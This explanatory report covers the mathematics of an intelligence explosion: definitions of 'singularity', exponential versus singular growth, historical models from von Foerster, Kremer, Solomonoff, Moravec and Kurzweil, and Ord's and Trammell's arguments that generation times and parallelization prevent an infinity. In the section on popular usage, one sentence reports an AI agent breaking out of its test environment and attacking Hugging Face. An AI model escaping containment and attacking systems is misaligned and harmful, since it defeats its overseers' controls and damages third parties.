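# What an intelligence explosion requires: exponential growth, singularities and the returns to research

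## What the words mean and how the growth curves differ

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over much of the work of building better AI systems, making AI progress far faster. Many people also call this "the singularity". In mathematics, a quantity approaching a singularity passes every finite level before some fixed date. Hardly anyone who studies AI progress expects machine intelligence to do that. Researchers disagree about whether automated research would speed up AI progress, by how much, and for how long before something slowed it down again.

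The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, he argued, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. Good gave no equation for his argument and did not address the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

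### Senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" is a little older. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which life as people know it could not go on. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the word to machine intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the creation of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

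Later writers used the term in so many ways that Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings. Four of them matter most for what follows.

- **Accelerating change.** Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known proponent.
- **A limit to prediction.** Change becomes so rapid, or the minds behind it so superior, that nobody can foresee what comes next. This is the main sense in Vinge's essay.
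- **An intelligence explosion.** Smarter systems produce still smarter ones in a strong feedback loop, as Good proposed.
- **Infinite progress.** The rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time.

Of the last, Sandberg remarks that "few, if any, hold this to be plausible". The one possible exception he found was a theory of the physicist Frank Tipler about the final moments of a collapsing universe. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is likewise unsure whether anyone in the field believes it, even among those whose equations contain a singularity. They expect the equations to stop fitting before the date arrives. Sandberg's complaint is that the name has misled critics, who assume that a technological singularity must be a mathematical one and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. (His list also has a sense that is close to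 the reverse of the popular one: the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow.)

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil rejects the literal reading, explaining that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary that outsiders have trouble seeing past, and not to infinity.

Popular usage in 2026 is looser still. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same on X (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, *Fortune*). A few days earlier, an AI agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Altman had in mind a gradual change during which daily life still seems normal. Brian Jackson, an analyst, told *Fortune* that he disagreed,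 because he thinks a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. People who define the word this differently can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the singularity has come.

### Four growth curves

A growth rate is the proportional increase in a quantity per unit of time, and the doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives two examples in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A bank account that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23. Under exponential growth, the growth rate and doubling time stay constant. The other curves differ in how these two numbers change over time.

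Four quantities all start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. The first grows linearly, adding 0.5 every year. The second grows exponentially, doubling every two years. The third doubles once in the first two years, twice in the next two, four times in the two after that, and so on. In the fourth, each doubling takes half as long as the last: two years, then one, then six months.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential, no asymptote | Singular |
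|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | no finite value |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 128 | – |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | 2.1 billion | – |

The last column stops at year 4 because the doubling times, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, add up to exactly 4 years. Each doubling takes half the time left until year 4, which always leaves time for another. Infinitely many doublings therefore happen before year 4, and the quantity passes every finite level. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at year 4, called its asymptote, without touching it. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used this pattern in a 1985 model of AI progress.

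The third column also outgrows every exponential, since its growth rate rises without limit, but it has no such line. It reaches 2.1 billion in year 10 and will be vastly larger but still finite in year 12. So both of the last two columns are "super-exponential", but only the final one is "singular". People easily confuse the two terms. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date even though the growth looks like the approach to an asymptote.

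Felten wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. In the comments under the post, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected that human population had done so over most of history, with its growth rate rising from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano didn't expect growth rates to rise forever either, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if they rose far enough above today's.

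An exponential has no special date, although its graph can seem to show one. If you plot ten years of the second column, scaled to fill the page, the line stays low for most of the way and then turns sharply upward near the right-hand edge. People call this bend the "knee" and can mistake it for the moment of take-off. If you plot the next ten years, rescaled to fit, the curve looks identical but the knee comes a decade later, because every ten-year stretch is the same 32-fold rise. The writer Kevin Kelly makes this point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his site The Technium. He argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity arriving in 1800.

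Kelly went on to call the mathematical singularity an illusion, which is too strong. A singularity read off an exponential curve is an illusion, but the one in the singular column falls at year 4 no matter who draws the graph or when. The date can be calculated from the growth rate, which at every moment equals one divided by the number of years remaining.

Kurzweil, whose charts Kelly was criticising, conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but replied that its consequences differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas the same eightfold growth from 10 million nodes changed the world. An exponential process can therefore have an important date, but the date depends on a threshold in the world that the curve crosses, and anyone who proposes such a date has to argue for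 the threshold separately.

### The equation dA/dt = kA^p

Most mathematical work on the subject starts from one equation, in which A stands for software quality. This is how good AI algorithms are, usually measured by how little computing power they need to reach a given level of performance. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. By that measure, A doubled about every nine months.

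The equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. Behind it lies the thought that better AI contributes to finding further improvements, so the speed of progress depends on the level already reached. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1), and from there the three regimes follow.

If p is below 1, the proportional growth rate falls as A rises, but A can keep growing. With p = 0 it grows linearly, and with p = ½ it eventually grows like the square of time. If p is exactly 1, the growth rate does not depend on A, so growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A goes to infinity at a finite date.

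Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With p = 2 that factor is one half, as in the singular column of the table. With p = 1.5 it is about 0.71, and if the first doubling takes two years, the asymptote lies 6.8 years from the start. With p = 1.1 and the same first doubling, each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last, but the curve still has an asymptote, 30 years from the start. With p = 0.5 each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

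No value of p produces the growth in the table's third column, because p = 1 gives only exponential growth and any p above 1 gives an asymptote. Ord produces it by replacing the power of A with A log(A). Each doubling of A then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas it leaves the rate unchanged in the exponential column and doubles it in the singular column. A modeller who writes dA/dt = kA^p has therefore assumed, before looking at any evidence, that super-exponential growth must be singular.

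Economists call p = 1, which gives exponential growth, a "knife-edge" because the slightest deviation tips growth into one of the other regimes. Some have argued that it is the only believable value for the growth of knowledge. They found it absurd that knowledge should have started from zero at a definite moment in the past, as p below 1 implies, or become infinite at a definite moment in the future, as p above 1 implies. Sandberg seems right to reply that the equation need not hold for all time, and that a model with p above 1 can describe a period of real growth well until other forces take over. The value of p can also change during that growth. Cunningham and colleagues use the percentage rise in dA/dt caused by a 1% rise in A, which equals p in this equation, and let it vary, so that growth can accelerate for a while and then lose momentum.

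The shape of a growth curve also depends on the measure used. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale. Ord notes that their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Singular growth remains singular on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, its logarithm does too.

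### Rival definitions

Researchers who use the same mathematics still define the main terms differently. In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, uses the term for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. An event could easily meet the second definition but not the first, since capabilities could accelerate that much and remain finite.

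From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" in Chan and colleagues' sense, and "singular growth" for growth that passes every finite level before a fixed date. An intelligence explosion in this sense does not require a particular growth curve. Ord points out that if AI research ran ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year with no change in the shape of growth. In the table, the exponential column would still double at a constant pace, but it would reach 32 after one year instead of ten.

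Economists have their own definitions, and Tom Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) collects many of them. William Nordhaus counts economic growth above 20% a year as a singularity, a rate that is very high by historical standards but still finite. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish a "Type I" growth explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every moment, from a "Type II", in which output becomes infinite by a certain date. These two types match the last two columns of the table.

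"Recursive self-improvement", or RSI, is used even less consistently. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found three meanings. Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy count any feedback from AI into AI development, so by their definition RSI is already happening. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and they wrote in June 2026 that this had not yet happened. The same month, Clark distinguished that "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. Ord, like Musk and Karpathy, uses the term broadly, including full automation, cases where humans still do almost all of the work, and even loops whose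 gains quickly fizzle out.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid RSI as a technical term and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", which is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. In the equation, this means that p is above 1 while those inputs stay constant. Ord uses r for p, but Chan and colleagues use r for a different quantity, the returns to research effort, which compares how much extra research discovers with how fast new ideas get harder to find.

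## Models in which growth reaches infinity on a date

The most famous model in which growth reaches infinity on a specific date describes human population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the number of people on Earth would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Later writers proposed a mechanism for this kind of growth and replaced the people in the model with machines.

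### World population and 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food and space, and then their numbers level off. The three authors thought that people might be different because people communicate. They can form coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition may be a more effective one. So the authors let the growth rate rise with some power of the population, and looked for the power that best matched the historical record. They arrived at

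N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, with N in place of A, this corresponds to a p of 2.01. Each doubling therefore takes about half the time remaining.

| Year | Population by the formula | Time to the next doubling |
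|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 1,020 years |
| 1000 | 187 million | 517 years |
| 1500 | 362 million | 265 years |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 64 years |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 34 years |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 17 years |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 3.5 years |
| Mid-2025 | 131 billion | 8 months |

With only three fitted constants, the formula matched 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of about 7%. The date also did not depend much on the latest figures. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the same equation and the evidence of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way for its own date. That margin reflects the scatter in the data and is valid only if the equation continues to hold, which the data could not test.

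The authors knew the equation broke down at some point. They ran it backwards for fun and found that a population of one, a hypothetical Adam, would have lived 200 billion years ago, long before any astronomer's estimate of when the universe began.

How seriously they meant the prediction of an infinite population is harder to settle, but the best reading is that it was a warning presented as a serious forecast. Their subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing, and the paper ends by proposing a way to stop that growth. A "peoplo-stat", named by analogy with a thermostat, would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its level. *Time* magazine (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and used the equation to draw attention to the trouble ahead. The forecast date, 13 November, was also his birthday.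 The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers and found no statement of his intent. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and in public he always treated the forecast as serious. When *Science* sent him a reply to the article, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the reply was a joke.

Harold Dorn, an early critic of the forecast, wrote in *Science* in 1962 that events would prove it unreliable in record time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). He was wrong, because through the 1960s and 1970s the hyperbola was more accurate than conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low. The real population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, according to MacEachern in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would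 End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

The trend behind the formula had ended thirty years earlier. The growth rate of world population peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and then began to fall. The formula gives a growth rate of only 1.6% for 1963 and does not reach 2.3% until 1984. Because real growth had run ahead of the formula, the formula took decades to catch up, and the forecast looked excellent during that time even though the acceleration it depended on had ended. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". For mid-2024 the formula gives 76 billion people, while the United Nations estimates 8.2 billion. The predicted date passed last month, with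 about 8.3 billion people alive.

Fertility fell as contraception spread, more women went to school and took jobs, and families moved to cities. In a *Science* essay that Nautilus summarised in *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of a particular era for permanent ones. Birchenall adds that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The formula would eventually have failed even if people had gone on wanting large families, because from mid-2025 on it requires the population to double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes.

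Fits of this kind can also rest on very little data. Sandberg's survey includes an equation that Gerald Hawkins based on five data points, for the dates of "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking. In the equation, each gap between mindsteps is a quarter of the one before. Any series of dates whose gaps shrink by a fixed factor converges on a date, which in Hawkins's case is 2053.

In October 2026, a month before the "doomsday" predicted by the population model, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) remarked in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that hyperbolic growth was back as a hypothesis about software. Applying the population curve to software requires a reason why growth should speed up with size, and the reason given for people, "coalitions", is vague.

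### Kremer's model of people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a better reason: more people have more ideas, those ideas improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. Sandberg sets out the equations in a few steps.

Let L be the number of people and T the level of technology. Output is proportional to (TL)^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. If the population doubles and technology stays the same, output less than doubles, so output per person falls. Kremer then assumes that population adjusts until output per person is just enough to live on. The level of technology therefore determines the population. If α is ½, for instance, doubling the level of technology supports twice as many people.

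New technology comes from people who build on existing technology, so dT/dt = BLT, where B is a constant. Dividing by T gives a growth rate of BL. Technology thus grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, and since population follows technology, so does population:

dL/dt = cL²

for some constant c. This is singular growth with p = 2, almost exactly the exponent that von Foerster and his students had found by fitting.

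In this model, technology grows exponentially if the population is fixed, and the population stops growing at the subsistence level if technology is fixed. The asymptote appears only when both can grow, because a larger population speeds up technological growth and better technology supports a larger population.

Kremer checked the model against very long-run population estimates and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population size over most of history. This supports the mechanism, although Robin Hanson found that a short series of exponential growth modes fits the history of world output better than a hyperbola does.

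Growth reaches infinity in Kremer's model because the model assumes that people turn every gain in output into more people. Kremer did not forecast that this would happen. When incomes rise well above subsistence and parents choose smaller families, more ideas no longer lead to more people who can think of new ones. An AI company might restore the link between output and the number of researchers, because it can turn money and better technology directly into more researchers by buying computers. Ray Solomonoff described this version of the model eight years before Kremer.

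### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) starts his calculation when machines can solve problems about as well as a human computer scientist. When he wrote, a few thousand creative scientists and engineers were doubling computing power per dollar about every four years. He reasoned that once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, the doubling should take two years. As the price of computing falls faster, a given budget buys more artificial researchers, who shorten the next doubling again.

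To make this exact, let c be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, with the human part equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the humans have. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

In the first equation, money buys researchers, and it buys more of them as x rises. In the second, the growth rate of x is proportional to the number of researchers. The constant, 0.1733, is ln 2 divided by 4, which gives the usual four-year doubling when c is 1. Together the equations become

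dc/dt = R + 0.0866(c² − 1)

The equation again has a squared term, and for any positive R the community becomes infinite at a finite time. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, because most of the growth in c comes from cheaper computing.

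His example used the middle case. He guessed that a computer with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand of them would have cost 100 billion dollars that year and, at the usual rate of progress, would cost 100 million dollars in 2025. If someone spent ten million dollars a year from 2025 on, the "infinity point" would come about 11 years later, around 2036.

Solomonoff did not believe the predicted infinity would occur. He wrote that such infinities in science usually show that the equations stop being valid near that point. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. It had done so until then only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could foresee several more, but beyond those he had "only … a faith based on performance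 of the past".

He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and forecast instead that the research community would grow by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years. He compared the effect to getting relativity, the car, the aeroplane, nuclear weapons, lasers and the computer within one year.

Even growth by a factor of 100, rather than to infinity, follows nearly all of the curve. In the middle case, c takes more than five years to go from 1 to 2. It reaches 10 about 14 months before the infinity point, and 100 only six weeks before it. By then computing power per dollar must be doubling every two weeks. If the world is unlikely to be able to design, manufacture and install new chips that fast, the equations are likely to fail well before c reaches 100. Every model in this family is affected by how short the generation time, the length of one such cycle, can get.

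The second equation also omits the possibility that ideas get harder to find. A community 100 times as large improves chips 100 times as fast, however good the chips already are. In afterthoughts printed with the paper, Solomonoff was more optimistic still. He expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share all their information, whereas human scientists have to communicate by talking. Current models of AI research quantify both effects.

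### How fast machines must improve

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) which assumptions make growth reach infinity on a date, and how far one can weaken them before it no longer does.

He began with two quantities, world knowledge W and computer speed V, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of humans add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. That is ordinary Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to speed, and the solution is V = −1/t, which becomes infinite when t reaches zero. Moravec thought it most realistic to add the two contributions:

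dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 represents the humans' contribution and V the machines'. While V is small, the human term dominates and the curve is almost indistinguishable from Moore's law. The curve is still less than 1% above a pure exponential when the time left before it reaches infinity is enough for about seven more doublings at the old pace. Someone in this model who could observe only the speed of computers would get very little warning.

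Moravec then questioned his own premise. V = e^W holds if innovations multiply one another, as when a better sorting algorithm runs on a better processor design built from smaller circuits. But much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through a growing stock of it takes computing power. So he let speed rise more slowly with knowledge. To his surprise, the equations still produced a singularity when V was e raised to the square root or fourth root of W. They did so even with V = W², which he justified by supposing that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in line with knowledge. Growth became exponential only when he set V = W.

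A later version, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), solves the case of a single quantity that grows at a speed equal to its own size raised to the power 1 + 1/n. If the quantity starts at 1, it reaches infinity at time n. An exponent of 2 puts the singularity at time 1, an exponent of 1.1 at time 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at time 100.

The border between exponential and singular growth therefore lies closer to the exponential than any power above 1, and finding it requires logarithms. A plain logarithm, as in Ord's A log(A), does not produce an asymptote. According to Sandberg's account of these models, squaring the logarithm, or raising it to any other power above 1, produces a singularity.

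Adding up the doubling times shows why. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With a plain logarithm, the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the number of doublings so far, so the next ones take about 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit, so infinitely many doublings cannot happen by any date. With the squared logarithm, the next doublings take about 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and the sum never exceeds 1.65 years. The total time is finite only if the growth rate rises faster than in proportion to the number of doublings.

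The mathematical difference between the two cases is clear-cut, though it would be hard to notice in a laboratory. In the first, non-singular case, the quantity doubles more than 12,000 times in the first ten years, which multiplies it by a number with over 3,700 digits. No physical machine could follow either curve for long. Whether a model has an asymptote is therefore a poor guide to whether it describes an upheaval.

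Moravec attached no date to these results. He had shifted and scaled his quantities to remove the constants, so one unit of time in his equations could be a year or a century. With V = W², the solution is W = tan(t), which has infinitely many singularities, and he remarked that he liked the one at π/2. He was working out what his assumptions implied, and he never offered the infinities as a forecast.

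The programmer Hal Finney had tried similar mathematics and doubted that it applied. In *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), a mailing-list thread, he argued that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more computers and people would get harder. Another contributor complained that such exercises reinvented fifty years of growth economics. Both criticisms had some merit. In these equations, Moravec weakened the link from knowledge to speed but kept the link from speed to new knowledge fully proportional, which is the assumption Finney disputed.

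### Kurzweil's curve and the year 2045

In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil argued against growth that reaches infinity on a date. He found it hard to justify theoretically why knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to its size raised to a power above 1, but he could justify a logarithmic factor. He explained that when the number of internet users doubles, the internet's value to him does not double, but it serves twice as many people, so its total value should grow like n log n. He thought the data might support a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. He tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

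His own model has two steps. In the first, knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, each in proportion, so knowledge grows exponentially. In the second, the resources that people devote to computing also grow exponentially, and the growth rate of knowledge rises with them. Knowledge then grows as a double exponential, which is finite at every date.

Sandberg pointed out that resources in Kurzweil's model grow independently of knowledge. If better technology made the economy richer and some of the extra wealth went into computing, resources would depend on knowledge. Knowledge would then grow at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than 1, and the asymptote would return. Kurzweil's conclusion that growth stays finite therefore depends on leaving out a feedback that probably exists to some degree. His stronger argument is that infinite information is implausible,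 which counts against any equation with an asymptote, however well motivated.

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045, therefore cannot mark a point where his curve becomes infinite. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He chose that threshold because he thought reaching it would profoundly change human life. If computing power doubled every year, a threshold of a million times would have put the singularity in 2035, and a threshold of a trillion times in 2055.

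## Why a real feedback loop is not expected to reach infinity

Economists still publish models of AI that reach infinity on a specific date. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. It produces a singularity within six years if AI takes over all software research and automates 5% of the research in other sectors. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, explain in a supplement to their paper that such an infinity is impossible because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The equations that produce the infinity leave out the time each improvement takes. Ord adds that time and works out how the result changes.

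### When continuous growth reaches infinity

Ord begins with a more general version of the equation dA/dt = kA^p. He writes dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that turns the current level of A into a speed of progress. At speed f(A), climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to climb all the way to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

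If this integral converges to a finite number, A passes every finite level before time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero, or A would stop rising.

If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, the integral equals 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If f(A) is A or A log A, the integral is infinite, so A remains finite at any finite time. Growth under A log A is still enormous. If A starts at about 2.7, it passes 10^100 after 5.4 units of time. After 231 units, it passes 10^(10^100), which has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

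Ord thinks A log A could describe a real research community, because researchers learn a little from one another, so each of A researchers might contribute in proportion to log A. Kurzweil made much the same argument about the internet. Ord concedes that growth could easily fall outside the narrow range between exponential and singular if ideas get harder to find.

The blow-up condition depends on how fast A grows at every level, all the way to infinity. Slow growth at one level can be offset by faster growth at a higher one, so no measurement over a finite range of A can establish whether the condition holds.

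### When each round takes time

A differential equation assumes that every gain in A speeds up research at the same instant. In practice, developers train an AI system, the system helps with research, and the results go into the next system. Ord therefore models the loop in rounds. If Aₙ is the level after n rounds, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If f(A) = A² again, A starts at 1 and each round lasts a year, then A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five years. In the fifth year alone it doubles almost 11 times. But A is still finite at any given date, because the loop has completed only finitely many rounds and each has added a finite amount. The same holds for every f, however fast it grows. The continuous equation with the same f reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when A in the loop has only reached 2. The difference arises entirely because the continuous equation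 reinvests each gain at once and so compounds infinitely often within that year.

If the generation time, the length of each round, can never fall below some minimum, A can grow no faster than it would if every round took that minimum, so it stays finite. The doubling time is a misleading guide, because in the example it falls towards zero, as it does in singular growth, even though there is no singularity.

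Ord then lets the generation time vary and proves a theorem. A reaches infinity on a date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The gains from successive rounds add up without limit, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

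Generation times that halve every round meet the Zeno condition. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink, but they fail the condition because their sum has no upper limit. When the condition is met, A reaches infinity in finite time even if each round adds only 1, or if the rounds add 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. A singularity in a loop made of rounds therefore depends almost entirely on the rounds getting faster, rather than on each round achieving more.

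Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as Ord shows with two extreme cases. In the first, the generation time shrinks as 1/n, which is slightly too slow, so there is no singularity even though each round multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the generation time shrinks as 1/n^1.01, which is just fast enough, so there is a singularity even though the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

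Yet the loop without a singularity is far more explosive. If A starts at 1 in both loops, A in the loop without a singularity goes through 2, 8 and 2,048 and reaches a number with 620 digits after about 2.1 units of time. The singular loop reaches infinity after about 100.6 units, and halfway there A is only about 70, after more than 10^29 rounds. If the unit is a year, each round at that point takes less time than light needs to cross an atom. The theorem correctly identifies which growth ends in infinity, but it does not rank growth by how much it would change the world.

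### What keeps the generation time above zero

Suppose the first round of AI improvement takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into six months, but the 21st would have to take less than eight seconds. In that time, AI systems would have to find an improvement, test it and build a better successor.

Frontier training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and better hardware usually requires manufacturing and construction that take years. Ord gives a wider range of times. Replacing extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Designing a better method of pretraining, the long first stage of training on a mass of data, takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets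 it use tools, in seconds.

Ord doubts that the fastest loops could drive an explosion by themselves, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will find some improvements and then run out of them, unless something else also improves the model inside the scaffold.

The slower loops may speed up. An AI system could make training more efficient, so that its successor trains faster and helps to find the next saving sooner. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explored this idea, but by Ord's account they do not suggest that the savings could continue indefinitely. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues list both workarounds and find it unclear how far either can go. Ord bases his case for a minimum generation time on engineering judgement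 and does not derive a figure for it. But any minimum above zero, even a millisecond, would be enough to rule out an infinity.

Li and colleagues reach the same result with a delay in place of rounds. In their model, an improvement in AI immediately makes new ideas harder to find, but adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay. They prove that any such delay prevents a singularity, however high the returns to research. If the returns are high enough for acceleration, A eventually grows as a double exponential. With a delay of three months and Chan and colleagues' central estimates of the returns, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a hundredfold total rise in A would become a ten-thousandfold rise after 6.4 months, and a hundred-million-fold rise after another 6.4 months.

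The proof does not cover a system with a second feedback channel that acts instantly. A real channel always takes some time, so this exception gives little reason to expect an infinity. It matters more for the pace of a finite explosion, because quick improvements to scaffolds or to trained models could keep progress accelerating between training runs.

### Why more researchers cannot remove the wait

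An automated laboratory could respond to slow rounds by running more researchers at once. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this works only up to a point. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but a research team that does the same work twice gets a second copy of the same discovery, which is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, run them side by side and combine the results.

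Standard growth models include diminishing returns to research labour, but they put no upper limit on the speed of progress. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, doubling it again makes progress 2.25 times as fast, and enough researchers could make any advance arbitrarily quickly. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

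He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time. One example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. The effective research effort is then the smaller of the raw research input and the amount this technology can absorb.

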